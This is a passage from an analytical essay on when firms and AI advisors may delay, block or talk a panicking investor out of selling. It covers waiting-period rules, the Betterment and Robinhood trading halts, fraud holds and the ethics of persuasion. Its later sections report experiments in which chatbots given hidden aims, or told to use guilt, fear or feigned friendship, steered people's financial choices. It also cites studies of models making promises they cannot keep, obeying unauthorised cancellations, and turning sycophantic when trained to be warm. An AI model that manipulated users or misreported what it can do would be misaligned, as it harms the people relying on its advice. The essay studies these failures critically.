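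The conflict is easier to settle if Ana can cancel the rule at any time but the cancellation takes effect 72 hours later. British gambling sites already do this with deposit limits, which customers can lower at once but must wait at least 24 hours to raise. Ana then keeps her authority over the money when she is frightened, and the rule she set while calm only limits how quickly she can act.

This doesn't remove the problem entirely, since Ana could also object to the delay on cancelling, and at some point the firm has to refuse her. It can defend refusing if she chose the rule for nights like this and can still go ahead on the third day if she wants to. A rule that kept her in stocks until she was 65 would need a far stronger argument, because her decision at 44 would override her later wishes for two decades.

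### Panic, a change of mind and new need

The effect of Ana's three-day wait depends on why she is selling. If she is panicking and the fear passes by the weekend, she cancels the order, and the wait has done what she set it up to do.

She may instead have sincerely changed her mind after learning that she can't sleep with 80% in stocks. If she still thinks so on the third day, the firm sells, and her standing plan should change as well. Waiting costs her little on average, but prices move in the meantime. At a yearly standard deviation of 20%, her $60,000 of stock funds would typically gain or lose about $1,300 over three days, and could easily move three times that in a crash.

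A waiting period can't always distinguish fear from a real change of mind. A 72-hour rule prevents only those decisions driven by fear that passes within 72 hours. A longer wait would prevent more of them but would also obstruct more people who mean what they say, which is a good reason to keep the wait short.

A new need is different because waiting doesn't remove it. If Ana has lost her job, she will need the rent money just as much on the third day. Holding her to the rule would mean applying it to a situation she probably wasn't thinking about when she made the rule.

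### Can the software keep the promise?

A chat assistant may agree to a waiting period it cannot carry out. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders. In the basic set-up, the models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again. Four small open models promised something impossible, or claimed to have done it, in 46% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, did so in 4%. If an assistant that cannot act later tells Ana, "I'll hold your order until Friday and then place it", nothing will happen on Friday unless she writes again.

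Models can also mishandle cancellations. Wei and colleagues tested six models in simulated office chats where one person requested a task and someone later called it off. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, went ahead in 69% of runs after the requester directly cancelled the task. An advisor with that fault could sell Ana's funds on the third day even though she had cancelled on the second. GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but without a stated rule it dropped the task in 83% of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to. If Ana shared a chat with her brother, he could end her commitment by asking.

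Keeping a written record of promises and releases, and having a clear rule about who may cancel, fixed many of these errors. For a sale of this size, the firm's order system should probably time the waiting period, and the language model should only explain it.

### Terms for a defensible commitment

Ana should propose the rule herself or show that she understands it. The firm could ask her what would happen if she lost her job during the wait, and decline to set up the rule if she can't answer. This requirement leaves out people who don't know they panic, who may need the rule most. The firm can still warn and advise them, but binding them would impose a delay without their consent, and the firm couldn't defend that by pointing to Ulysses.

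The rule should also name the actions it covers, such as selling more than half of her investments within a week. A vague instruction like "stop me doing anything stupid" would leave the firm to make a judgment that outsiders make badly. But Ana can get around a precise rule by selling 45% tonight and the rest next week. Nor would the rule stop her from putting the $20,000 from her bond funds into a cryptocurrency, unless she had included that too. Some evasion is tolerable, since a person who plans her sales over two weeks is no longer acting in a midnight panic.

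An expiry date, perhaps after a year, keeps a client's advance commitment from binding her long after her circumstances have changed. But the commitment could lapse the week before a crash, or come up for renewal during one, when she is least likely to agree. The firm could ask her to renew a few months early. If she declines during a crash, the firm should accept her answer, because renewing the commitment against her will would be the firm's decision rather than hers.

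Finally, the commitment has to yield to emergencies, even though anyone can falsely type "I lost my job". The bank in Ashraf and colleagues' study asked for proof, such as a hospital bill or a death certificate, and no client used the exit in the first six months. No one in John's study used an exit within six months either, though emergencies were common. The exits in John's study covered illness, death in the family, relocation and natural disasters, but not a lost job, which is the emergency Ana is most likely to have.

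Demanding proof at midnight would also delay payments to the people who need money fastest. The firm could instead release a fixed sum immediately, say $12,000 from Ana's bond funds, and ask for evidence only above that amount. Ana could then pay her rent if she is telling the truth, and if she lied in a panic, she would have sold only 15% of her portfolio and kept her stock funds.

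## Refusing, delaying or blocking an order

Suppose Ana never agreed to a waiting period, but the firm holding her account stops the sale because it thinks she is panicking. American firms have delayed orders from large numbers of customers at once, and the law gave them more freedom to do so than many customers expected.

### From declining to trading against her

The table ranks four ways to stand in Ana's way, starting with the one that leaves her most able to act.

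| Act | What the advisor does | What Ana can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to help | Won't explain the sale or submit the order | Sell by another route within minutes |
| Delaying | Holds the order and carries it out later | Wait, and accept whatever the price is then |
| Blocking | Rejects the order and sets no date for accepting it | Move her account to another firm, which can take days |
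| Acting against her instruction | Makes a trade she didn't want | Reverse it, if she notices, at whatever price she can get |

A robo-advisor could act against her instruction without anyone intending it, if it received her order to sell but still bought the $4,000 of stock funds that her plan calls for.

The ranking depends on the details. A two-month delay would probably hurt Ana more than a block she could get around in a week. Hiding any of these acts from her makes it worse, because she won't look for another way to sell if she thinks her order has gone through.

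### The Betterment halt

The robo-advisor Betterment made no trades from the market's opening at 9:30 until about noon on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union. American shares had their worst day in ten months. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that clients didn't know about the halt and that the firm's reason was to protect them from the higher cost of trading in extreme volatility.

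The spread between buying and selling prices widens when traders are nervous, so selling immediately can cost more than waiting. Suppose Ana wants to sell $60,000 of exchange-traded funds, which trade throughout the day, and the wider spread takes an extra 0.5% off the price she gets. Selling immediately would cost her an extra $300. Waiting saves her that money only if the price doesn't fall by as much in the meantime. This reason for a short delay doesn't apply to ordinary mutual funds, which trade once a day at the closing price.

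Betterment already held back orders for the first half hour of every trading day. Its spokesman, Joe Ziemer, told American Banker that staff extended the pause while they waited for the spread to narrow, then began processing the orders at about 11:45. The firm emailed the financial advisers who used its platform for their clients. It sent nothing to retail clients because, Ziemer said, they rely on its expertise for day-to-day decisions.

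Under Dworkin's definition, the halt was paternalistic unless clients had consented to it, since Betterment held up their money for their benefit and said it gained nothing. Its contract warned that access might be "limited or unavailable during periods of market volatility", which sounds more like a warning about a website outage than about a deliberate halt. The CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) points out that the contract also didn't specify what would start or end a halt.

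Ziemer offered a better defence in InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016). He said people were mistaking Betterment for a day-trading platform when it was a "discretionary adviser", meaning one that clients authorise to choose trades for them. This justifies delaying trades that Betterment chooses itself, such as rebalancing. It is much less convincing as a reason to delay a withdrawal, because a client who lets a firm manage her savings hasn't necessarily agreed to let it keep them when she asks for them back.

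Rivals quickly said that they had kept trading, which also helped promote their services. Wealthfront called the market orderly, and SigFig's chief executive said firms should halt trading only when trades aren't going through properly. Clients of Vanguard's advice service had to phone an adviser before they could trade, and calls ran 70% above forecast that day. Vanguard's spokeswoman described the adviser as "an emotional circuit breaker", but said the firm would make the trade if a rattled client insisted, so Ana could still sell there after an adviser had tried to dissuade her.

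Some people in the industry defended the halt as protection against panic. Lex Sokolin, of the technology firm Vanare, did not object to a firm shielding clients from well-defined behavioural mistakes if it disclosed the practice. Aaron Klein, who ran the risk-analysis firm Riskalyze, called the halt paternalistic but defensible for retail clients. He objected to locking out professional advisers, who had hired Betterment to carry out their decisions.

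But Betterment said it halted trading because of trading costs, so it could resume as soon as those costs fell. A halt meant to stop panic would have to last until people calmed down. The halt also delayed clients who wanted to buy at lower prices, and preventing panic selling can't justify delaying purchases.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, asked its newsletter readers whether firms should limit clients' trading in response to market events without permission. Of the 644 who answered, 66% said never, 19% would allow it when the firm thought it was in the client's interest, and 15% would allow it in extraordinary situations. The respondents chose to take part and were probably mostly investment professionals, so the poll is weak evidence of what clients want.

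The halt probably made little difference to most people's savings. Michael Kitces, whose network of advisers used Betterment, said that most of the market's fall came in the first half hour, when the platform never trades, and that prices were flat afterwards.

Massachusetts regulators objected to the unequal notice and, in a letter dated 14 September, asked Betterment to treat all clients equally in its communications, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment Played Favorites With Clients* (2016). In Financial Planning's *Regulators scrutinize Betterment after trading delay*, Ron Rhoades, a professor who advocates fiduciary standards, says that Betterment breached its duty but that the breach may not have harmed anyone. Brian Hamburger, whose consulting firm had Betterment as a client, says Betterment broke no rules.

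Betterment's chief executive, Jon Stein, had already told CNBC that the only change he would make was adding a notice in the app (Shidler, 2016, *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading*). A notice would have answered the regulators' complaint, but a client who wanted her money at 10 a.m. would still have had to wait.

### The GameStop limits

The online broker Robinhood stopped customers from buying certain shares in January 2021 because it had to raise cash. GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops, had become a craze among small investors, and its share price rose more than 700% between 21 and 27 January. At the time, trades took two days to settle. Until they did, a broker had to deposit its own money with a clearing house, which protects each side of a trade in case the other doesn't pay. The required deposit grew with trading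 volume and the size of price swings.

On the morning of 27 January 2021, Robinhood's total deposit requirement was $282 million, according to *In re: January 2021 Short Squeeze Trading Litigation* (Grant, 2023), a federal appeals court ruling. Just after 5 a.m. the next day, Robinhood learned that it had to deposit more than $3 billion extra by 10 a.m. The clearing house soon reduced that amount to about $734 million. Robinhood then let customers sell GameStop and several other shares but not buy them.

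If Ana had been excited about GameStop instead of a cryptocurrency, the limit might have saved her a lot of money, because by mid-February the shares had lost more than 80% of their late-January price. But Robinhood said it imposed the limit because of its deposit requirements, so under Dworkin's definition the limit wasn't paternalistic, even if it helped some customers.

Customers suspected that Robinhood was protecting the trading firms that handled its orders. Those firms provided most of its revenue, and some were losing money as GameStop rose. Grant found only insinuations of this motive in the complaint. Other investors accused Robinhood of conspiring with one of the firms, Citadel Securities, and lost too. Inside Class Actions' *Game Stopped Eleventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Meme Stock Antitrust Lawsuit* (2024) explains that they had not shown harm to competition in the markets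 they named.

### Must a firm carry out an order?

Robinhood's customers argued that it had a duty to carry out their orders. Grant agreed that brokers are their customers' agents and owe them fiduciary duties, but only for the tasks they take on. Robinhood had never agreed to accept every order, because its contract let it "refuse to accept" any transaction at its sole discretion. The court also held that an implied promise of good faith couldn't override this explicit right, and that the customers couldn't sue for negligence over a purely financial loss.

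A firm that blocked Ana's sale under a similar contract would have a strong defence. But Robinhood's customers hadn't argued that the contract was unenforceable, and the contract stated that the company gave no investment advice. Grant cites an earlier Florida case in which a court found that a broker had broader duties after he phoned a client and urged him to cancel an order. An AI advisor that spends 20 minutes trying to talk Ana out of selling looks more like that broker than like Robinhood, so arguing with her could give the firm more legal duties towards her than silently blocking the sale would.

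British law is stricter about bank payments. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters tricked a woman into sending £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a payment its customer has clearly authorised, and that it is up to the customer to judge whether the payment is wise. The government has since let banks delay payments by up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

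American mutual funds also have little freedom to refuse. The Investment Company Act of 1940 generally bars a fund from suspending withdrawals or postponing payment for more than seven days, except in emergencies. On 18 November, the Senate passed a bill that would let funds freeze suspicious withdrawals by older investors, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*. The bill then needed the president's signature. It wouldn't help a fund that wanted to keep Ana invested, because she is 45 and nobody is exploiting her.

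### Best-interest duties and warnings

Regulation Best Interest requires American brokers to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. This duty doesn't apply to Ana's order if she decides to sell without a recommendation. A registered investment adviser, such as a robo-advisor, owes a broader fiduciary duty. Massachusetts adopted a rule holding brokers to the same standard, and a court upheld it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Massachusetts Court Validates Broker Dealer Fiduciary Duty Rule* (2023). None of these duties clearly authorises a firm to keep Ana invested after she has rejected its advice.

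European law is more explicit about clients who reject a warning. Under the EU directive MiFID II, a firm that sells a complex product without advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the client, who may still ask to go ahead. The firm can usually skip this test for ordinary shares and simple funds that clients trade on their own initiative.

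The EU rules also require firms to handle comparable orders promptly and in sequence, unless market conditions make this impracticable or the client's interests require otherwise. A European robo-advisor might use that exception to defend a halt like Betterment's. It would still have to tell retail clients promptly about any serious difficulty in carrying out their orders, so failing to tell them about the halt would be much harder to defend.

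Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding causing them foreseeable harm and helping them pursue their financial objectives. The rules call for appropriate friction where customers are at risk but forbid unreasonable barriers. A warning and a question about whether Ana needs the money would satisfy both requirements. A three-day block might prevent some harm, but the firm would have to explain why it was reasonable for someone who had understood the warning.

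### Suspected fraud

Suspected fraud is a firm's best reason to delay an order. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers, allows one kind of hold under *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The rule applies to customers who are 65 or older, and to younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The firm must also reasonably believe that someone is financially exploiting the customer or will try to.

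A firm that places a hold has to start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must also tell the account holder and any trusted contact about the hold and the reason for it, unless it can't reach them or suspects them of involvement. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add ten if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the case to a regulator, agency or court. Firms don't have to use these holds.

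In January, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed letting firms delay a transaction by an adult customer of any age for up to five business days if they reasonably believe that someone is defrauding the customer. It cited research suggesting that strong emotion makes people easier to deceive. The delay would give the firm time to talk to the customer away from the fraudster and try to change her mind.

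FINRA had considered ten days but chose five, partly because of the possible cost to investors and concerns about their autonomy. After firms and investor advocates asked for a longer limit, FINRA raised it to ten days in the version it sent to the SEC in August, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants the rules to make firms' duty to act more explicit.

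The proposal could matter if Ana wants to buy a cryptocurrency. If she found the coin herself on a large exchange, she is taking a foolish risk with her own money. If a man she met online last month told her to send $80,000 to a little-known trading site, her broker has good reason to suspect fraud. She could be equally excited in both cases, so the broker needs to ask who suggested the purchase and where the money is going.

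A firm can justify holding a payment even when it is far from certain that the payment is fraudulent. Suppose that holding an honest customer's payment costs her $2,000, while stopping a fraud saves $80,000. A hold then does more good than harm if the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 41. In the earlier example of panic sales, more than a third of the sellers had to be mistaken for blocking to do more good than harm, because the benefit of stopping each mistaken sale was much smaller. These sums are invented, but money sent to a fraudster is often gone for good, whereas Ana still has $80,000 after a panic sale.

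### Incapacity and typing errors

Incapacity is harder to handle than exploitation because a customer may be unable to make a decision even when nobody is exploiting her. FINRA considered allowing holds in such cases but received too few comments to decide. A broker could instead call the customer's trusted contact, though only 42% of investors in a 2024 survey said they had named one. If a firm treated fear like Ana's as incapacity, it could take control of almost anyone's account in a market crash.

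A typing error is much easier to deal with. If Ana means to sell $6,000 of stock funds and types $60,000, she doesn't want the trade she has ordered, and asking her to confirm the amount will usually reveal the mistake. American regulations also require brokers with direct market access to have systems that reject orders outside preset price and size limits.

A case at Citigroup shows why firms block some errors outright. In May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The rest set off a pop-up with 711 warnings, most of them visible only by scrolling down, and the trader clicked past it. About $1.4 billion of shares sold before the trader cancelled the order. A shorter warning might have worked better, but no customer would have wanted the bank to carry out the mistaken order.

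In cases of fraud or typing errors, the firm can look for a fact that would change the customer's mind, such as who really owns the trading site or an extra zero in the order. Ana's answers to the advisor's questions revealed no such fact. If the firm still blocks her sale, it is acting on its own view of how much risk she should take.

### Who has to decide on a hold

A broker that relies on FINRA's rule on exploitation must identify, by job title, the people who may place, extend or end a hold, and they must work for the firm in a supervisory, compliance or legal role. An AI advisor can therefore flag a suspicious order, but one of these people has to place the hold. The August proposal would also let firms authorise staff who specialise in protecting older investors or preventing fraud.

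Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI instead of writing separate ones. FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules cover AI just as they cover other technology, and the EU's markets regulator told European firms something similar that year. So if a broker's AI advisor wrongly delays an order, the broker can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. These rules apply much less to a general chat assistant whose developer isn't a broker or investment adviser.

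### What a three-day block could cost Ana

Suppose the firm blocks Ana's sale for three days and then lets it go through. Her stock funds are worth $60,000 when she places the order, and her bond funds stay at $20,000. The table ignores tax and interest.

| Market move during the block | Total if she sells tonight | Total if she sells after three days | Effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks fall 10% | $80,000 | $74,000 | −$6,000 |
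| Stocks rise 10% | $80,000 | $86,000 | +$6,000 |

The firm can't know which will happen. If stocks earn 8% a year on average, she would gain about $57 on average by staying in the market for three more trading days. Her typical gain or loss over three days is about $1,300, so the expected $57 is barely a reason to block her order. The block helps much only if she was wrong to want to sell and it changes her mind, and a warning might also have changed her mind.

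Under a contract like Robinhood's, Ana would bear the $6,000 loss or keep the $6,000 gain, but she never agreed to take that risk. A robo-advisor would still collect its fee during the block and might lose only her goodwill. Even FINRA's protection for firms that hold orders in exploitation cases covers only specified FINRA rules and doesn't by itself stop a customer from suing, though some state laws give firms further protection.

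The firm could promise to cover any loss from the block and let Ana keep any gain. At the same yearly volatility of 20%, the promise would cost the firm about $500 per block on average, and more in a crash. The bigger risk is that many customers would lose money at once. Suppose a firm with a million customers blocked 3,090 panic sales at the same time, each for $60,000 of stock. A 10% fall during the block would cost the firm about $18.5 million.

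Few firms would accept that risk to stop panic sales they can't reliably identify, so they would have a strong reason to block orders only when they have better evidence, such as signs of a known scam or an obvious typing error. A promise to compensate Ana wouldn't give the firm authority over her savings, and it might not cover the harm if she missed her rent. Without that promise, though, she would bear the losses from the firm's mistake.

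## Emotional support and manipulation

If a firm blocks Ana's sale, she can see the block and complain. An AI advisor could instead talk to her until she no longer wants to sell. Some of that talk would be kind, since a person who has just lost $20,000 may need comfort before she can think about anything else. But comforting her also gives the advisor influence, which it could use in ways she would object to if she understood them.

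### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation lies between giving people reasons and forcing them. One common view is that it bypasses a person's reason. A hidden message in a film that made viewers thirsty would be a clear case, if such messages worked. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle explains why this view is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it leaves out guilt trips and nagging, because the victim thinks about those and gives in anyway. If it covers every influence that isn't a reason, it includes too much, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking or dressing smartly for a job interview.

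*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares the manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person's mind: belief, desire and emotion. Each has a standard to meet. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the choice they face. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what is important. A manipulator tries to move one of these away from its standard. For example, while Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack truthfully reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off. This has nothing to do with the visit, but he hopes she will be too anxious to argue.

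*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a teenager who nags for a phone and hides nothing. Susser and colleagues reply that people can allow for an influence they can see, so an obvious guilt trip is a failed attempt at manipulation.

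### Four replies to Ana

Suppose an advisor is considering four replies to "sell everything". In this version of the case, Ana has two children.

1. "That's a frightening number to see at midnight. Your order can't go through before tomorrow, so you have time to think about it."
2. "American stocks have recovered from every crash in their history."
3. "Your children are counting on this money. How will you explain this to them?"
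4. "I'd hate to lose you. We've been through so much together."

The last comes from a robo-advisor's chat assistant when she asks to move her money to another firm.

| Reply | Does it bypass her reason? | Does it push a belief, desire or emotion off course? (Noggle) | Is it hidden and does it exploit a weakness? (Susser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming her | No, it gives her time to think | Only if her fear is justified | No, unless the firm conceals why it wants her calm |
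| Stressing recoveries | No, it gives her a reason | Yes, if the advisor leaves out the bad cases on purpose | Perhaps, since she could look up the rest but may not think to |
| Invoking her children | Partly | Yes, if it makes her feel guiltier than the facts warrant | Usually not, because she can see what it is doing |
| Feigning friendship | Largely | Yes | Yes |

Calming Ana is harmless if her fear is exaggerated and the advisor tells her the truth. But if she has lost her job, her fear draws her attention to the rent. An advisor that soothed her until she stopped worrying about it would weaken an emotion that fits her situation.

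The sentence about recoveries is true, but it leaves out how long the recovery from the 1929 crash took, which the advisor could add in one more sentence. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of a relevant fact as manipulation, and that seems right here. On the bypassing view, the advisor has done nothing wrong, because it has given Ana a reason.

Mentioning her children can be fair. An advisor might say, "You told me that $15,000 of this is for your daughter's university fees in two years. Do you want to keep that part safe, whatever you do with the rest?" The fees may well be a reason to sell some stocks. The version in the list prompts her to imagine a shameful conversation and gives her no information about the money. It is hard to class as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' account, since a guilt trip is easy to see. But if the assistant mentioned her children because its records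 show that she backs down whenever someone does, it has hidden the reason for its choice of words, which would be manipulation under their account.

Only the feigned friendship fails on all three accounts. It encourages Ana to feel loyal to a product, and that loyalty is irrelevant to whether another firm charges less.

Philosophers developed these accounts for people, who have intentions. A language model rewarded for keeping customers might start using guilt trips even though nobody at the firm planned it. Michael Klenk's view, described in the encyclopedia, handles this case better. Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent because they use whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A firm that rewards its assistant for keeping clients and never checks how the assistant keeps them fits that description well.

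### Does a good aim excuse the method?

The advisor may mention only the recoveries because it has good grounds to think Ana will be better off holding on. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever is at stake. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more common view is that manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it.

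Another of the encyclopedia's cases is closer to Ana's. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. He is supporting a decision she made herself, and most people would probably forgive him. Even so, it would have been better to support it honestly.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards their own goals, because it leaves them unable to understand their own choices. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears, and who is glad but also confused and suspicious about the cause. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need experiments to show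 that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

If the reply is right, autonomy alone isn't enough reason not to mislead Ana, but there are others. Nobody's life is in danger, the advisor could make the message honest by adding one sentence, and the benefit of misleading her depends on where prices go next. A one-sided message also takes away her best chance of noticing that the advisor has misjudged her.

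A user's consent could make an emotional appeal less manipulative. Suppose that last year she wrote, "If I panic, remind me about the kids, and don't be gentle." If she panics now, the assistant could repeat that request to her and do as she asked. Because she would know what it was doing and why, the reminder would be more like a commitment device than a trick.

### How comfort becomes a sales method

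An assistant usually has to detect that someone is upset before it can comfort them. Ana's midnight message makes this easy, but software can also infer distress from subtler signs. Susser and colleagues describe internal Facebook documents, published by an Australian newspaper in 2017, about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never targeted advertisements this way.

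The assistant may then help her with bills and budgets for months, earning her trust and learning that she likes charts, hates jargon and goes quiet when someone mentions her children. A good human adviser would learn this too and use it to explain things in a way that suits her.

The trouble starts when the firm rewards the assistant for something other than helping her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robo-advisor tests two replies on clients who want to leave during a crash, with 10,000 clients in each group. 60% stay after a plain statement of costs and risks, compared with 64% after the message about friendship. The firm keeps 400 more clients with the second reply, and if each has Ana's $80,000 and pays 0.25% a year, it earns an extra $80,000 annually. A system that automatically favours the more successful reply will choose the message about friendship. This is ordinary product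 testing, and it can lead to manipulation that nobody intended.

How a firm makes money shapes what its assistant learns to say. A robo-advisor gains when frightened clients stay, a broker when they trade, and a chat company when they keep subscribing. A bank may gain by moving them into a "safer" fund with higher fees. If four assistants comfort Ana about the same fear and then each recommends a different action that profits its owner, at least three of them probably aren't responding to her needs.

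### Warmth, trust and perceived risk

Reassurance can change how much risk people take even if they learn nothing new from it. In *Money Doctors* (2015), the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed that people pay investment managers partly for peace of mind. In their model, trusting the manager makes an investment feel less risky. A textbook formula shows what this could do to Ana's portfolio:

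share in stocks = expected extra return ÷ (discomfort with risk × variance)

Suppose stocks earn three percentage points a year more than bonds, with a standard deviation of 20%, so the variance is 0.04. If Ana's discomfort is 0.94, the formula gives 0.03 ÷ (0.94 × 0.04), or about 80% in stocks. If the crash doubles her discomfort, the recommended share in stocks falls to 40%. An advisor that comforts her until her discomfort returns to 0.94 raises it back to 80%, although neither the odds nor her savings have changed.

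In the model, this can be worth paying for, because nervous people would take too little risk on their own. It also lets managers charge more than their services cost to provide. When clients are too optimistic about an investment, managers profit by going along with them, which is bad for the Ana who wants to buy a soaring cryptocurrency.

Jonathan Levav and Jennifer Argo found a small-scale version of this effect in *Physical Contact and Financial Risk Taking* (2010). Participants took more financial risk after a female experimenter patted them lightly on the shoulder, apparently because they felt more secure, though the pat contained no information about the investments. Christian Hildebrand and Anouk Bergner found something similar with conversation in *Conversational Robo Advisors as Surrogates of Trust* (2021). People trusted a robo-advisor that chatted with them more than one that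 used ordinary forms. They also thought better of the firm behind it and were more willing to accept its recommendation.

Human-like design doesn't always increase an advisor's influence. In Back and colleagues' trading game, players sought advice from a chatbot named Charles less often than from a plain button. Friendliness may also reduce the quality of the advice. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and they were especially likely to agree with a false belief when the user sounded sad. This fits the finding that most models endorse rash plans more readily when users are distressed. A developer could train for warmth and accuracy together,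 so the study doesn't show that every warm model must be unreliable. But a developer that tests only whether frightened users like the assistant could easily miss a loss of accuracy.

### Chatbots told to steer investors

Three experiments measured how far chatbots can move people's financial choices when someone gives the chatbot an aim. The largest, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance or health.

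The 3,309 people in the finance part divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two invented funds. In Britain and the United States, the steadier fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25%. Some participants then read cards with one-sided arguments for one of the funds. The others talked to the model, which had a secret instruction to promote one fund. Its instructions also called for manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and prohibited deception and made-up facts in the rest. Everyone then divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small bonus on their chosen mix.

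| Result in the finance part | Cards | Model with a secret aim | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved most of their money to the other fund, as promoted | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved at least half of the remaining money into the fund they already preferred, as promoted | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to see a professional adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

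The first row covers people who initially opposed the promoted fund, and the second covers those who favoured it or were neutral. The model clearly beat the cards in the first three rows, but the differences in the last row could be due to chance. Telling the model to manipulate made a significant difference only in the second row.

These results show influence, but not necessarily harm. Neither fund was plainly worse, so someone who switched may have had a good reason. Staking the bonus wasn't foolish either, because participants understood that it could double, stay the same or halve. People can also ask questions in a conversation of at least five exchanges, which they can't do when reading cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why the model did so well in finance.

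The finance results also can't show whether manipulative tactics were responsible for the model's influence. The researchers counted such tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their automatic counting method only there. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to use them and in 8.8% when they gave it only a secret aim. People were less likely to come to agree with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt. Those appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

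### Hidden aims in shopping advice

In a smaller experiment, described in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. The financial decisions were about purchases, and each offered one good option and three clearly harmful ones, such as a product that did far more than the person needed. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. One tried to help them, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

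The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people moved towards a harmful option in the financial cases.

| Assistant | According to the abstract | According to the results section |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 28.3% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 61.4% |
| Hidden aim plus tactics | 59.6% | 59.6% |

The gap between the helpful assistant and the one with only a hidden aim is therefore 26.5 percentage points using the abstract's figures, or 33.1 using the results section's. The results section is probably right, because its figures reproduce the paper's reported effect size of 0.68, while the abstract's give 0.54. Both sets of figures support the same conclusion.

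The list of tactics didn't make the assistant more harmful. Similarly, in the finance part of the DeepMind study, explicit instructions to manipulate added little. A developer that wants to prevent manipulation therefore has to examine the aim it has given the assistant, as well as ban tactics like guilt trips and false urgency.

Most people didn't seem to notice the assistant's hidden aim. In the financial cases, 87% of those who used the assistant with only a hidden aim called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the helpful assistant. People who used the assistant with added tactics were more suspicious, and 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Sabour and colleagues also found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move towards harmful financial options. For safety, the researchers had screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress,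 so we can learn little from the experiment about the users who might be easiest to exploit.

### The Bayreuth experiment

Researchers at the University of Bayreuth designed a choice in which one fund provider was worse whatever the market did. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people an income of 100 units in each of six periods and asked how much of it they wanted to invest every time. Only then did participants see the two providers, which tracked the same index but charged different fees:

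- Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value.

For someone investing x units each period, the final value is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. Market returns multiply both by the same amount, so they don't affect which is better. For someone investing all 100 units, the values before market returns are 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B, so B is better. For someone investing 40, they are 34.58 with A and 32.98 with B, so A is better. The two options are equal at about 66.7 units.

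Some investors chose alone. Others consulted a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote one provider picked at random. Others consulted a person who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider. Some chatbot users learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice.

| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted the worse one |
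|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
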